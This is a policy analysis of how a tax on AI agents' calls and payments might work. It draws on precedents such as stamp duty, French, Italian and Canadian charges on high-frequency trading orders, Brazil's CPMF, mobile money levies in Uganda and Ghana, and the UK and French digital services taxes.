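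A government might still look for something it can withhold that agents' owners need. The most direct copy of stamp duty would make untaxed contracts unenforceable in court. That wouldn't deter anyone from evading the tax on a 2-cent purchase, because nobody would sue over 2 cents. It would be a stronger deterrent where the buyer may have to prove a right years later. For example, a company that buys a license to train a model on a newspaper's archive might need to show that license to a judge. A web domain is even more like a share, since the buyer controls it only through an entry in a central registry. Agents can buy both, but such purchases are a tiny part of what they do.

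Buyers of licenses would probably also put off paying the tax, as the owner of an unstamped document can. If they could pay late, they would pay the tax only on the few licenses that ended in a dispute. A stricter law could make untaxed contracts permanently void, but then anyone who regretted a deal would have a reason to look for a missing tax receipt. A seller who had already been paid might refuse to deliver, and the buyer would have no remedy.

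Access to a national market looks more promising at first. Some data sellers, like shares in Volvo, are hard to replace. An agent that needs the official record of who owns a house in London has to get it from HM Land Registry. If the registry added a tax to its fee, the agent's owner could not avoid it by running the agent in another country.

But unlike shares, data can be copied. A firm abroad could buy each record once and sell copies to everyone else, at least until the record went out of date. Banks do something similar with depositary receipts, which the UK addresses with a higher entry charge. That charge equals the tax on three ordinary share purchases, but one copy of a database might replace a million calls, so a similar charge would be hard to apply to data. Contracts can forbid resale, but someone has to detect it. Even without resale, most data that agents buy has foreign substitutes,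 so its sellers could lose customers to foreign competitors, as Swedish brokers did.

A government could also require foreign sellers to register before selling to its residents, and have any that refuse blocked. Large online marketplaces would probably cooperate, because they have other business in the country to protect. But a small data service that accepts stablecoins can sell without a marketplace. Even if it wanted to comply, it would have to find out which country each buyer was in, which is also a problem for taxes on digital services.

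Licensed money comes closest to a share register. A smart contract records how much USDC, the stablecoin used for nearly all x402 payments, each address holds, and a transfer takes effect only when the contract records it. Circle, the issuer, can also freeze an address. A government that licenses Circle could in theory require it to have the contract deduct a tax before completing any transfer, much as CREST collects the tax when it transfers shares.

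This register's weakness is that it records the payment, not the purchase. An investor must be entered in a company's share register to become the legal owner of the shares, but an agent can avoid USDC and still get the price history it is buying by paying some other way. The form of money makes little difference to the buyer, just as the choice of broker made little difference to foreign investors buying Ericsson shares in the 1980s.

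## Taxes and fees on orders sent by trading machines

Taxes and fees on trading programs' orders are the closest existing parallel to a tax on agents' calls. The UK's tax applies when a share changes hands, but the programs that do much of today's share trading send far more orders than lead to trades, and they cancel or change most of them, often within a fraction of a second. France and Italy tax some of these cancelled and changed orders, and Canada's market regulator began charging firms for every message in 2012.

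### How France and Italy define the taxed orders

The French charge dates from August 2012, like France's tax on share purchases. AMAFI's *Taxe sur les transactions financières* (2026), a guide from the association that represents French financial-market firms, sets out the conditions. A firm owes the charge only if all of these are true:

- It operates in France and trades with its own money, not for clients.
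- An algorithm decides by itself whether and when to place an order, at what price and for how many shares. Software that only routes orders to an exchange, or looks for the best way to carry them out, doesn't count.
- The firm usually changes or cancels its orders within half a second. The tax authority takes the median time for each share over the previous month.
- On a single day, the firm's cancellation rate is above 80%.

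The cancellation rate counts shares, not messages:

cancellation rate = (shares in cancelled orders + shares in changed orders) / (shares in new orders + shares in changed orders)

The firm pays 0.01% of the value of the cancelled and changed orders above the 80% threshold. Suppose a program orders a million shares at €50 each and cancels 950,000 of them. The threshold is 800,000 shares, so the firm pays tax on 150,000 shares worth €7.5 million. The tax is €750.

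Italy's charge is similar. It started on March 1, 2013 for shares and on July 1 for derivatives, according to Borsa Italiana, the Milan stock exchange. CMS's *Tax Connect Flash Italy financial transaction tax*, a law firm's briefing, defines high-frequency trading as trading by an algorithm that automatically decides to issue, change or cancel orders within half a second. The initial rate was 0.02%, twice France's. It applied to the value of cancelled or changed orders above a daily threshold, which lawmakers left to a later decree, as FIRSTonline's *Legge stabilità governo rimanda la Tobin tax a marzo 2013* reported.

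Both countries exempt market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell the same share and earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker might offer to buy at €49.99 and sell at €50.01, which earns it about one cent per share traded. Whenever the market price moves, it has to replace both offers quickly, or a faster trader will take the outdated one. If it cancelled 99 of every 100 shares it offered, 19 of them would be above the French threshold. Without the exemption, the tax on those 19 would be 9.5 cents, while the firm would have earned one cent on the share it traded. It would have to stop making these offers, replace them less often or set its two prices much further apart.

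### Why the French charge raises almost nothing

The charge raised no revenue at first, according to a July 2013 parliamentary report cited in *La taxation des transactions financières* (Capelle-Blancard, 2024). *Amendement n° I-1499* (Labaronne, 2018) cites a February 2014 report by the government's finance inspectors that put the revenue at less than €100,000. At a rate of 0.01%, that corresponds to less than €1 billion of taxable orders. For comparison, Capelle-Blancard puts completed share trades in the French market at about €4,300 billion in 2022, or roughly €17 billion per trading day. A report for the National Assembly's finance committee, *visant à élargir l'assiette de la taxe sur les transactions financières* (Naegelen, 2023), still gives the revenue as zero, while the tax on share purchases raised nearly €1.9 billion in 2022.

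A trader can avoid the tax in several ways. In Capelle-Blancard's example, a trader orders 100,000 shares and cancels all but 25,000 a tenth of a second later. The cancellation rate is 75%, so no tax is due. The trader could also wait half a second and cancel the whole order. Because the authority looks at the median time to cancellation, a firm could apparently avoid the tax by waiting half a second on just over half of its cancellations and making the rest as fast as it liked.

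Many firms don't need these tricks because their trading is already exempt. According to France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, as cited by Naegelen, most high-frequency trading is market making, which is exempt. The exemption also covers firms that fill client orders in their usual business or hedge the resulting risk. Capelle-Blancard considers these activities so hard to define that professionals can easily claim the exemption.

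The largest gap is that the charge does not cover trading from abroad. A French company's foreign branch owes nothing, even when it trades French shares. Like Sweden's tax on brokers, the charge depends on where the trader is located, not on which country's shares are traded. Labaronne notes that the great majority of high-frequency orders for French shares come from abroad.

Low revenue doesn't prove that the charge failed, though. Beniken (2012), a tax lawyer, explained that the government made no revenue estimate because it designed the charge to curb speculation. If traders had stopped cancelling orders, the charge would have achieved its purpose and raised nothing. But revenue could also be low because traders avoided the charge by trading elsewhere.

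In France the second explanation fits better. The orders continue, mostly from places where the charge doesn't apply. Naegelen quotes an earlier paper by Capelle-Blancard, which concludes that the charge only moved the harmful trading to other countries. According to a deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale, the Cour des comptes judged in 2017 that France's financial transaction taxes together raised real revenue but had achieved none of their three aims, one of which was to tax high-frequency trading. In 2018 Labaronne proposed repealing the charge, mainly to start a debate about fixing it, and then withdrew the proposal. AMAFI's 2026 guide still lists the charge as law.

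Italy's results are harder to judge. Naegelen puts the Italian tax's revenue at about €500 million a year, but this figure combines revenue from share purchases, derivatives and high-frequency orders.

If a tax on agents' calls reduced the number of taxable calls, the government would have to count untaxed calls to learn whether agents were doing less or had moved to servers abroad.

### Canada charges for every message

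On April 1, 2012, the Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada, which then supervised the country's share trading, introduced a much simpler charge. Each firm paid in proportion to the number of messages it sent to Canadian marketplaces. High-frequency traders were the most affected because they send so many. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found that their daily messages fell by about 20% after the change. Malinova, Park and Riordan found consistent evidence in the same market in *Taxing high frequency market making* (2016). About four fifths of the high-frequency traders' messages were therefore still being sent and charged, whereas France collected almost nothing.

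Canada's fee on every message has the advantage of not requiring a definition of a machine. The French tax authority has to establish whether an algorithm chose the price and the quantity, and the firm that runs the algorithm files the tax return. Such a test would be easy to evade with AI agents. If a purchase were taxable only when software made the decision, a company could have an employee click "approve" on a list of 500 purchases that nobody had read. A fee on every message avoids this problem, but on the open internet people would have to pay it too, since opening a single web page can send dozens of requests.

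A regulator can also protect its revenue by dividing a fixed total among firms in proportion to the messages they send. If it has to recover $1 million a month and firms send a billion messages, each message costs a tenth of a cent. If every firm then cuts its traffic by 20%, the price rises to an eighth of a cent and the regulator still collects $1 million. A firm can lower its bill only by reducing its share of the messages. This works only if the regulator knows who all the firms are and they can't easily leave, because every firm that leaves raises the bill for the rest.

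Market makers can pass on a message fee by setting their buying and selling prices further apart, so an investor who wants to buy at once pays slightly more. A patient investor, who posts an offer and waits, might benefit because fewer market makers are competing for the same trade. The effect on a pension fund that spreads a large purchase over several hours is theoretically unclear, because the fund faces a wider gap between prices, but fewer fast programs may be trying to detect its purchases and buy ahead of it.

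### Are cancelled orders waste?

Supporters argue that these charges are useful even if they raise little money. An exchange has to process every order, and other traders have to keep up with them, but the sender usually pays little or nothing to cancel one. Capelle-Blancard notes that several prominent economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, doubt that high-frequency trading has much social value.

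*Order to trade ratios impact Italian stock market* describes penalties for firms whose orders lead to too few trades, an idea Mary Schapiro supported as head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A committee of the European Parliament suggested that trading venues charge members with more than 250 orders per trade. This limit is generous because it lets 99.6% of orders go unfilled, whereas the French threshold of 80% allows five shares ordered for each one traded.

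Critics reply that such charges reduce liquidity, which is the ease of buying or selling without moving the price. Tax Research UK (2013), a British blog, welcomed the Italian charge because it would reduce liquidity, arguing that the 2008 financial crisis had proved excess liquidity harmful. The crisis is weak evidence for this, because it grew out of mortgage lending, not quickly cancelled share orders.

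Better evidence comes from Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), who studied the French transaction tax introduced in 2012 in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*. They found no sign that the tax drove out harmful traders and left a better market, which is what supporters of such taxes hope for. Their results suggest that trading fell, which reduced liquidity and made the market work less well, although the overall effect was moderate. They also found that shares moved from short-term to long-term investors, which many supporters would count as a success. The study covers the French tax in general, so it can't show whether a charge on cancelled orders alone would do harm.

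The argument about waste applies only partly to AI agents. An agent's owner already pays for each call to a model, and so has a reason to avoid pointless calls. The argument is stronger for free websites, where an agent can request thousands of pages at the site's expense. But the site can limit those requests itself, or charge for them, for example through x402, so that the money goes to the site that bears the cost.

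A ratio would also be a poor test of waste. In the printer errand, the agent makes 200 calls and three payments, so 98.5% of its calls don't lead to a purchase. With a French-style threshold of 80%, 37 of those calls would be taxable. Yet the agent makes most of its calls to compare printers, which is the job its owner gave it. The owner could also escape the tax by splitting the purchases into about 50 small payments, whereas a levy on payments gives agents a reason to merge them.

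### Why an exchange can count messages

An order has no effect until it reaches a trading venue, and the venue's computers record what arrived, when, and from which member. Only approved firms can send orders directly, so a firm that refuses to pay can lose its access to the market. The venue also fixes the format of each message and treats new orders, changes and cancellations as separate types, which leaves little room to argue over what counts as one message.

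Even so, someone has to combine the records. Capelle-Blancard estimates that Euronext Paris, the main French exchange, handled only 26% of trading in 2022, with the rest spread over other platforms and private deals. Euroclear, a private company, collects the French tax on share purchases. Capelle-Blancard wants the tax authority to take over, with help from the market regulator, which he believes has the necessary data. But Naegelen reports that neither the regulator nor Euroclear knows the exact volume of purchases that investors reverse on the same day. France could probably calculate it from existing records, which is much easier than creating new ones.

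Agents' calls have no such central record. The company that runs the model sees 100 of the 200 calls in the printer errand, and each shop or data service sees only the calls that reach its own servers. Only the agent's owner, who would owe the tax, can see all 200. Making a call requires no license or membership that could be withdrawn. Calls also have no fixed format, so one shop may answer a request for ten product pages in a single call while another requires ten calls.

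A large model provider resembles an exchange in that it identifies its customers, logs their calls and can cut off those who don't pay. But anyone who wants to trade on the Toronto exchange has to send orders there, while an agent's owner can switch to a foreign provider or run a freely available model at home.

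## Taxes on bank debits and mobile money

Calls between programs leave no central record, but most payments pass through a company that keeps accounts. Brazil, Uganda and Ghana have required such companies to collect a small percentage tax on ordinary transfers. Brazil's tax raised about 1.4% of GDP a year. Ghana's raised about an eighth of what the government first forecast, and parliament repealed it after three years.

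### Brazil taxes every debit

Brazil's CPMF (the Portuguese initials for "provisional contribution on financial transactions") was a tax on nearly every debit from a bank account. It began in January 1997 at 0.20% of the sum debited, lapsed for five months in 1999 and returned that June at 0.38%. The rate stayed at 0.38% until the tax expired at the end of 2007, except for nine months at 0.30%.

The figures below come from Cintra's *Bank transactions* (2009). Cintra is an economist who proposed in 1990 that a single tax on bank transactions should replace nearly all of Brazil's other taxes, so he is not a neutral source.

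| Year | Rate | Revenue as a share of GDP | Share of federal revenue | Taxed debits as a multiple of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.20% | 0.83% | 4.4% | 4.1 |
| 2002 | 0.38% | 1.38% | 6.2% | 3.6 |
| 2007 | 0.38% | 1.40% | 5.7% | 3.7 |

Taxed debits came to several times GDP because the same money pays a supplier, then the supplier's staff, then their landlords. Between 1998 and 2002, the tax rate rose by 90%, but revenue as a share of GDP rose by only 66% because the tax base shrank by about an eighth relative to GDP. It then held steady for five years.

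Collection was simple. When a customer paid a bill of R$1,000, the bank also took R$3.80 for the treasury. The law based the tax on the banks' own accounting records (Senado Federal, 1996), so account holders did not have to file a return. Cintra puts the operating cost at almost zero.

The records also helped the government collect other taxes. If someone declared a small income but paid a lot of CPMF, the mismatch could trigger an audit, as World Tax Daily reported shortly before the tax expired. But Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, found that banks had misidentified exempt accounts and had no single method of calculating the tax. It also found that nobody was inspecting the banks, and that the treasury had probably lost money.

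### Endorsed cheques and other ways around the CPMF

Suppose a shop gives a wholesaler a cheque for R$100,000, and the wholesaler owes its own supplier the same amount. If the wholesaler deposits the cheque and then pays the supplier, the shop's bank and the wholesaler's bank each collect R$380 in tax. But if the wholesaler endorses the cheque, signing it over to the supplier, only the shop's account is debited and the R$380 is collected only once.

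The banks that collected the tax were also well placed to help people avoid it, and some did so as a service for their largest clients. They combined endorsed cheques with an exemption for transfers between banks' own accounts, apparently so that a client's money could reach its suppliers without passing through the client's account. Cintra reports that the Central Bank uncovered these schemes in 2002 and that the tax authority fined both the banks and their clients heavily.

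Netting could save even more. Two firms that owed each other R$100,000 and R$90,000 could cut their tax from R$722 to R$38.

Economists disagreed about how far people avoided the banks. A study for the Central Bank, *Os Efeitos da CPMF sobre a Intermediação Financeira*, concluded that the tax eroded its own base and reduced the number of cheques. Cintra replied that the value of cheques matters more than the number, and that the value fell sharply only from 2003, as internet banking and debit cards spread. But in his own table the value fell every year relative to GDP, from 198% in 1997 to 113% in 2002, which weakens his reply. Still, the government lost no revenue when people moved from cheques to electronic transfers, because the CPMF covered both.

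There is little sign that people moved to cash, which would have reduced tax revenue. Notes in circulation grew from 1.9% of GDP in 1997 to 3.1% in 2007, while money in current accounts grew slightly faster, from 3.0% to 5.1%.

The tax did more harm where the same money moved often. An investor who switched funds every month paid 0.38% twelve times, or about 4.6% a year. *A CPMF e o mercado acionário brasileiro*, a study of 545 Brazilian shares, found that the tax at its top rate reduced trading volume by 19%. Cintra instead blames depositary receipts in New York for the loss of trading. In 2004 Brazil created special investment accounts that let investors move money between investments without paying the tax each time.

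### Uganda taxes mobile money

Mobile money is a balance that people hold with a phone company and can send to each other by phone. Shopkeepers working for the company exchange it for cash. Many Ugandans without bank accounts rely on it.

On July 1, 2018, Uganda introduced a 1% tax on mobile money deposits, withdrawals, transfers and payments, according to UNCDF's *Understanding the consequences of mobile money taxes in Uganda*. If someone deposited 150,000 shillings (about $41) and sent it to a relative, who then withdrew it, the government could collect the 1% tax three times, for a total of about 4,500 shillings. The EastAfrican's *Unpopular mobile money excise duty pricks Uganda coffers* reports that the total charge on such a transfer rose from 1,000 shillings to 5,000.

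People protested in Kampala, and on July 11 the government promised to revise the tax. It later cut the rate to 0.5% and taxed only withdrawals. 256 Business News' *Mobile Money transactions fall $154 million after new tax* reported that the head of MTN Uganda, one of the two main operators, told a parliamentary committee that the company's revenue had fallen by 30% in July and its shopkeepers' business by 40%. MTN wanted the tax changed, so it had a reason to stress the damage. The total value of transactions later recovered, according to Africa Portal's *Digital Payments Taxation Factsheet Uganda* (2023).

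A recovery in the total doesn't show that the tax had no effect, because mobile money might have grown faster without it. Spadavecchia, Mugume and Apaa (2025), in *Mobile money tax*, approached this problem by comparing districts. They had records of more than 50 million transactions that one operator handled in 2018. They reasoned that people could leave mobile money more easily if they had cash machines nearby, and calculated:

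effect of easy alternatives = (change in use where cash machines are dense) − (change in use elsewhere)

Users in the districts with the most cash machines reduced their transactions by 4% to 12% more than users elsewhere. Comparing districts removes the effect of anything that hit the whole country equally, such as a bad harvest, but it does not give the total fall. The estimate also covers only people who made the same type of transaction both before and after the tax, so it misses anyone who quit. A household survey that includes those who quit found that people in the districts with the most cash machines were up to 9% less likely to have used mobile money in the previous week.

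The same study traced some of the money to banks. Withdrawals rose at the banks with the most cash machines, and more shopkeepers began taking deposits for banks. The average mobile money balance fell and stayed lower. This is slightly surprising, because a tax only on withdrawals gives people a reason to keep money on their phones and spend it from there. Many people probably stopped putting money into their mobile accounts because they expected to need it as cash.

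Rural users had fewer alternatives and were more likely to keep paying. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Hidden Costs of Taxing Digital Transactions* (2026) found a similar pattern in Tanzania, where mobile money use fell most among people in towns.

Uganda still charges the 0.5% tax. The Daily Monitor (2026), a Ugandan newspaper, reports that the government plans no change because such taxes are easy to collect.

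### Ghana exempts the first 100 cedis

Ghana tried to protect poorer users from its electronic transfer levy by exempting the first 100 cedis (about $10 at the time) a day. The government proposed a rate of 1.75%, reduced it to 1.5% after protests and began collecting in May 2022. It later cut the rate again, to 1% by the time of repeal, according to Launch Base Africa's *Ghana’s Fintechs Exhale as ‘Nuisance Taxes’ Finally Take Their Leave* (2025).

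The levy brought in only 12% of the initial target of 6.96 billion cedis, according to *Ghana's e-levy*, by researchers at the International Centre for Tax and Development. They attribute the shortfall to poor forecasting rather than poor collection, and note that the levy still supplied about 1% of Ghana's tax revenue. Collections passed 1.8 billion cedis in 2024, according to MyJoyOnline, but that was still only about a quarter of the original target.

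*The impact of electronic levy on mobile money transactions* (Takyi, 2025) used monthly data from January 2019 to February 2023 to forecast how much Ghanaians would have used mobile money without the levy. The actual value of transactions was 47% below the forecast and the number was 24% below, though the gap narrowed over time. These figures imply that the average transaction was about 30% smaller than forecast.

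People may have split large transfers to stay within the 100-cedi daily limit, or they may have made large payments in cash. Monthly totals don't show which. Splitting was slow because the limit applied to each day's total. At the 1.5% rate, someone who sent 300 cedis in a day owed 3 cedis, whether in one transfer or three, and had to spread the transfers over three days to owe nothing.

Splitting would be much easier for an AI agent if the limit applied to each account separately. A person would have to get or borrow another phone account, while an agent can open new crypto wallets in seconds and send the first 100 cedis from each. A single limit per owner would be hard to enforce when wallets are anonymous.

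Use of mobile money eventually grew again. Carreras, Diouf and Niesten (2024), in *The Ghana E-Levy*, attribute a positive long-term effect to the levy, especially on payments to formal merchants. Payments to registered merchants were exempt, so some people may have switched to them to avoid the tax. The levy may have contributed less to the wider recovery, which Abounabhan and Diouf note coincided with a cut in its rate.

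The exemption only partly protected the poor. ICTD surveyed 2,700 informal traders and workers in Accra before the levy began and estimated that the limit would shield some of the poorest, but that low-income users would still face the heaviest burden. *Mobile Money Taxation and Informal Workers* (Anyidoho, Gallien and colleagues, 2022) found that people in the same city who worked from home would bear more of the levy than street vendors and market traders. Inflation then weakened the exemption, and by January 2023 the 100 cedis had lost more than half their real value (The African Mirror, *Ghana’s e-levy is unfair to the poor and misses its revenue target*).

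The repeal took effect on April 2, 2025. Payment companies had to reprogram their systems and refund any levy charged from that date, according to EY's *Ghana's Parliament amends tax laws following the 2025 budget statement presentation*. The tax authority also lost a source of information it had been using, the levy's records, to find people with large incomes who had never registered for income tax.

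### Five agents and one tax

A tax on transfers also applies when businesses pay each other, so it cascades. If a product depends on n successive payments, each about as large as the final price, a tax at rate t totals about n × t of that price. At Brazil's rate of 0.38%, the tax on five such payments would total 1.9% of the price.

Suppose a client pays $1 for a market report from an AI agent. That agent hires a second one to do the research, the second hires a third, and so on up to a fifth. Each agent belongs to a different company, so there are five payments. A 1% tax on each payment collects 1% of their sum, which depends on how much each company adds to the price.

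| Who owns the agents | Sum of the taxed payments | Tax at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies, each adding almost nothing | About $5.00 | 5 cents |
| Five companies, each adding 10% to what it pays | $4.17 | 4.2 cents |
| Five companies, each adding 20 cents | $3.00 | 3 cents |
| One company | $1.00 | 1 cent |
| The client | Nothing | Nothing |

If every seller adds the tax to its price, the 5 cents in the top row become 5.1.

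The agents do the same work in every row. When one company buys the other four, only the client's payment remains taxable, and if the client runs all five agents itself, there are no payments to tax. Companies would rarely merge factories to save 4%, but merging agents may only require running them under a different company's account. Governments can avoid this problem by giving businesses credit for tax already paid, as value-added taxes do.

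Cintra argues that critics exaggerate the cascade, because payments early in a chain are usually much smaller than the final price. He assumes a tax of 1% on the payer and another 1% on the recipient. If the price doubles at each stage, the tax adds up to 3.9% of the final price, however long the chain. If the price rises only 10% at each stage, the total is 18.1%. Cintra calls the second case extreme, but it could be ordinary for agents that mostly pass work on to other agents.

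His simulations of Brazilian industry fall in between. A 2.7% bank transaction tax raised prices by 4.1% in the least affected industry and 11.1% in the most affected, or 1.5 to 4 times the stated rate. *Raising Revenue with Transaction Taxes in Latin America*, which models the whole economy, also finds that such a tax distorts the relative prices of what businesses buy from one another. A firm might then choose a worse supplier because fewer taxed payments went into making its product.

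### Is easy collection enough?

Supporters value these taxes most where a government struggles to collect other taxes. A street trader who never files an income tax return may still pay suppliers by phone. Coelho, Perry and Ebrill (2001), in *Bank Debit Taxes in Latin America*, reviewed six countries and concluded that the recent taxes had succeeded in raising revenue in the short term but had probably done significant economic damage. They expected such taxes to work better at modest rates and in countries where people use banks heavily.

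The longer-term evidence is less favorable. *The Rates and Revenue of Bank Transaction Taxes* examined six Latin American countries, including Brazil, and found that revenue at a given rate declined over time. Raising the rate shrank the tax base by more than it increased the yield. Brazil's figures from 2002 to 2007 don't fit this pattern. One reason may be that Brazilians had learned during decades of high inflation to keep their money in banks, which had built fast electronic systems to handle it.

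A tax that raises steady revenue can also have hidden costs. In *Os Impactos Econômicos da CPMF*, Albuquerque (2001) argued that the tax raised the interest the government paid on its own debt, so part of the revenue was fictitious. He also estimated a high deadweight loss, meaning the value lost when people give up useful transactions to avoid tax.

The evidence that the CPMF was unfair to the poor is mixed, according to an analysis quoted by the Tax Justice Network, because people without bank accounts did not pay the tax directly. They could still pay part of it through higher prices in shops.

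### Would agents switch more easily than people?

Cintra argues that the CPMF lasted because people keep using a taxed route as long as the tax costs less than the cheapest way around it. A Brazilian company that paid its suppliers in cash would have needed guards, vehicles and staff to count the money, to save only 0.38%. A Ugandan near a cash machine could avoid the mobile money tax at little cost.

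Many Ugandans avoided the tax by paying in cash. An AI agent can't do that, but it may be able to choose among several electronic routes, including cards, stablecoins and payment sessions. No study appears to have measured how agents respond to a payment tax, but they would probably respond faster than people. Carreras and colleagues found that people across Ghana knew little about how the levy worked, whereas a program can compare the full cost of every route before each payment. One change to widely used payment software could also switch thousands of companies to another route at once.

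The seller would have to accept the new route, and the saving would have to be worth the trouble. Avoiding a 1% tax would save $3 on the $300 printer but only 0.02 cents on the 2-cent price history. Large payments would therefore move to the new route first, as they did in Uganda, and a percentage tax raises most of its revenue from large payments.

The government would do best to tax every way of moving money at the same rate. Brazil came close, because the CPMF applied to all banks. Uganda taxed mobile money but not the shopkeepers who handled deposits and withdrawals for banks, and some customers switched to those shopkeepers. A tax on AI agents' card payments that left out stablecoins would create the same gap, and an AI agent could switch more easily than a person who has to go to another shop.

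## Digital services taxes

A government that taxes a seller's total revenue doesn't have to track each payment. A digital services tax takes a percentage of a large internet company's revenue from users in one country. The company adds up that revenue itself and files a return once a year. The UK and around 30 other countries have introduced such taxes over the last decade, according to TaxWatch, a British think tank.

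The older rules on corporate profits generally let a country tax a foreign company only on its physical operations there, such as a warehouse. But a search company can earn a lot from advertising to people in a country where it has hardly any staff. Companies can also move profits between countries on paper. Revenue is harder to disguise, because inflated costs don't reduce it.

### The French and UK designs

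The French tax authority DGFiP's guidance, *Taxe sur certains services fournis par les grandes entreprises du secteur numérique* (2021), and the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022) set out mostly similar rules.

| | France | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2019 | April 2020 |
| Services | Marketplaces and other services that connect users, advertising, sale of user data | Search engines, social media, online marketplaces |
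| Worldwide revenue from these services | Over €750 million | Over £500 million |
| Revenue from users in the country | Over €25 million | Over £25 million |
| Rate | 3% | 2%, with the first £25 million exempt |
| Where a user counts as being | Where the device is | Where the user normally is |

Suppose a marketplace earns £125 million a year in commission on sales that involve UK users. After a £25 million allowance, it pays 2% of the remaining £100 million, or £2 million. The tax applies to the commission rather than the price of the goods. A company with a thin profit margin can choose a rate equal to 80% of that margin, so at a margin of 1% it pays 0.8% instead of 2%, and a service that makes a loss pays nothing.

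France multiplies a service's worldwide revenue by a French share, such as the proportion of ads that people in France saw, and taxes the result at 3%. If a service earns €4 billion worldwide and its French share is 5%, the tax is 3% of €200 million, or €6 million.

Neither country bases its tax on the number of transactions, so merging many small payments into one doesn't reduce the tax. The thresholds also exempt nearly all small sellers. By the highest count, x402 payments total about $290 million a year, so even a company that received all of them would be well below the UK's £500 million threshold.

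### How companies locate users

Under *DST32000*, a page of the staff manual of HMRC, the UK tax authority, a person counts as a UK user if the information a company already holds makes it more likely than not that they are in the UK most of the time. HMRC's *DST33000* lists the usual evidence, including delivery addresses, payment details and IP addresses, which identify an internet connection. When the evidence conflicts, the company has to decide which is strongest. In one example, someone orders wine from an IP address in Lesotho, with a billing and delivery address in Runcorn, in the north of England. The buyer counts as a UK user, because an IP address shows only where someone was at that moment.

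France gives more weight to where the user is at that moment. A user is in France if their computer or phone is there, which the company can establish from the IP address, location data or a combination of clues such as account details. The user's home address can support this conclusion but isn't enough on its own. A Londoner who books a flight while in Milan is still a UK user, whereas a Parisian who does the same would probably not count as a user in France.

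Advertising revenue is taxed based on the location of the person who sees the ad, and HMRC's *DST26000* says the advertiser's location is irrelevant. On a marketplace, both the buyer and the seller are users, so a sale can be taxable when only one of them is in the country. The UK halves its charge on such a sale if the other party is in a country with a similar tax.

### What the UK has collected

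The National Audit Office found that 18 corporate groups paid £358 million in UK digital services tax for 2020–21, its first year, and that five of them paid 90% of it. It also found that this revenue was 30% more than HMRC had forecast. HMRC had cut its forecast by a fifth because it expected companies to find legal ways to pay less, but it later saw no sign that they had. Setting up the tax cost HMRC £6.3 million, less than 2% of the first year's revenue.

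HMRC was worse at predicting who would pay. Half of the 18 payers were not on its list of 20 expected payers, and 11 groups on the list paid nothing, in some cases because the pandemic had hurt their business. IFC Review quotes Sarah Olney, who chaired a parliamentary committee's inquiry, as saying that such a large surplus suggested a flaw in the forecasts. Forecasts this inaccurate are a poor check on whether companies have paid enough.

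Revenue from the UK's digital services tax rose from £380 million in 2021–22 to £808 million in 2024–25, according to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025). It reached £944 million in 2025–26, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026) reports that only 32 companies paid this amount, an average of about £30 million each. The tax still raised only 0.1% of the £966.4 billion in revenue reported in HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*.

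The evidence on compliance is weaker. In 2022 HMRC had found no losses, but it hadn't audited the data behind any return. It had issued only two penalties, both £100 fines for late filing. The 2025 review is reassuring, though it is the government's assessment of its own tax. It again reports no avoidance or fraud, and describes most errors as honest mistakes or disagreements about what the law means.

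HMRC thinks large companies are unlikely to evade the tax because the damage to their reputation would outweigh the savings. This seems reasonable for Google or Amazon, but it wouldn't apply to an anonymous seller with a crypto wallet.

The UK has not had to pursue a company abroad for refusing to pay. Of the first 101 groups that HMRC examined, 86 had some presence in the UK. By 2025 HMRC had contingency plans for the others but hadn't used them, because every group had promptly paid what HMRC identified as due. Before the tax began, officials discussed blocking the websites of companies that didn't cooperate, or making foreign companies pay a deposit before they could reach UK users, but decided that neither was necessary.

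Another way to tax foreign companies is to collect from their customers, as India did. Under a levy that began in 2016, an Indian business that bought online advertising from a foreign company withheld 6% of the payment and sent it to the government. The government could therefore collect the tax from a business in India even when it couldn't reach the foreign seller. A government could ask large companies to do the same when their agents buy from foreign services, since these companies already keep accounts and file tax returns. Getting households to do this would be much harder.

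### Disputes over what counts

Small differences in a contract can change whether the UK tax applies to revenue. The National Audit Office gives the example of a social media company that offers its users a game made by another firm. If the company buys the game and resells it, the sale is outside the tax. If it lets users buy directly from the firm, it is running a marketplace, and its revenue from the sale is taxable.

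In principle, any marketplace could avoid the tax by buying goods and reselling them. HMRC considers this unlikely because the marketplace would become responsible for the quality of everything it sold, and the law has a rule against arrangements made for a tax advantage. Reselling would be less risky for an AI company. If its agents need weather data, the company can buy it in bulk and include it in its own service, or connect the agents to an outside seller and take a commission. The customer might not notice the difference, and weather data is less likely than physical goods to be faulty or need a refund.

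Even when everyone agrees that revenue is taxable, a company may not know how much of it comes from one country. HMRC's *DST29000* describes an advertising campaign that earns £9,000 from 75,000 views in the UK and 25,000 elsewhere. If the company can't tell directly how much it earned from UK users, it could use any of these methods:

| Method | UK revenue | Tax at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views, at the campaign's price | £6,750 | £135 |
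| UK views, at the usual UK price | £7,500 | £150 |
| Usual UK share of revenue in such campaigns | £8,000 | £160 |

The highest result is 19% above the lowest, and HMRC would accept all three as "just and reasonable", depending on the information available. France's use of national shares leaves less to judgment, but a simple count of ads would understate what a company earns in rich countries, where ads usually cost more.

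The companies supply the data for these calculations. France requires them to keep the records needed to calculate the tax for as long as the tax authority can reopen a return (DGFiP, 2021). The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC compare returns with contracts, management accounts and, where necessary, data on internet traffic. An auditor can do this for 32 companies, but it would be impractical for the tens of thousands of tiny sellers that use x402.

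### Who bears the cost

Amazon, Google and Apple said they would pass on the UK tax. eBay acknowledged that it paid or expected to pay the tax, but the National Audit Office doesn't list eBay among the companies that planned to pass the cost on.

Google added 2% to the price of ads shown in the UK and 5% in Austria, the same as the tax rates there. It added less than the 3% tax in four other countries: 2% in France, Italy and Spain, and later 2.5% in Canada. Amazon raised its sellers' fees by 2% in the UK and 3% in France. Apple adjusted what app developers earned from sales in the UK, France and Italy.

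On a £20 sale with a 15% fee, Amazon's UK increase raises the fee from £3.00 to £3.06. Amazon's tax on that fee is just over 6 pence, so the seller covers almost all of it at first. The seller may then raise the product's price, or Amazon may hold back a later fee increase to keep its sellers.

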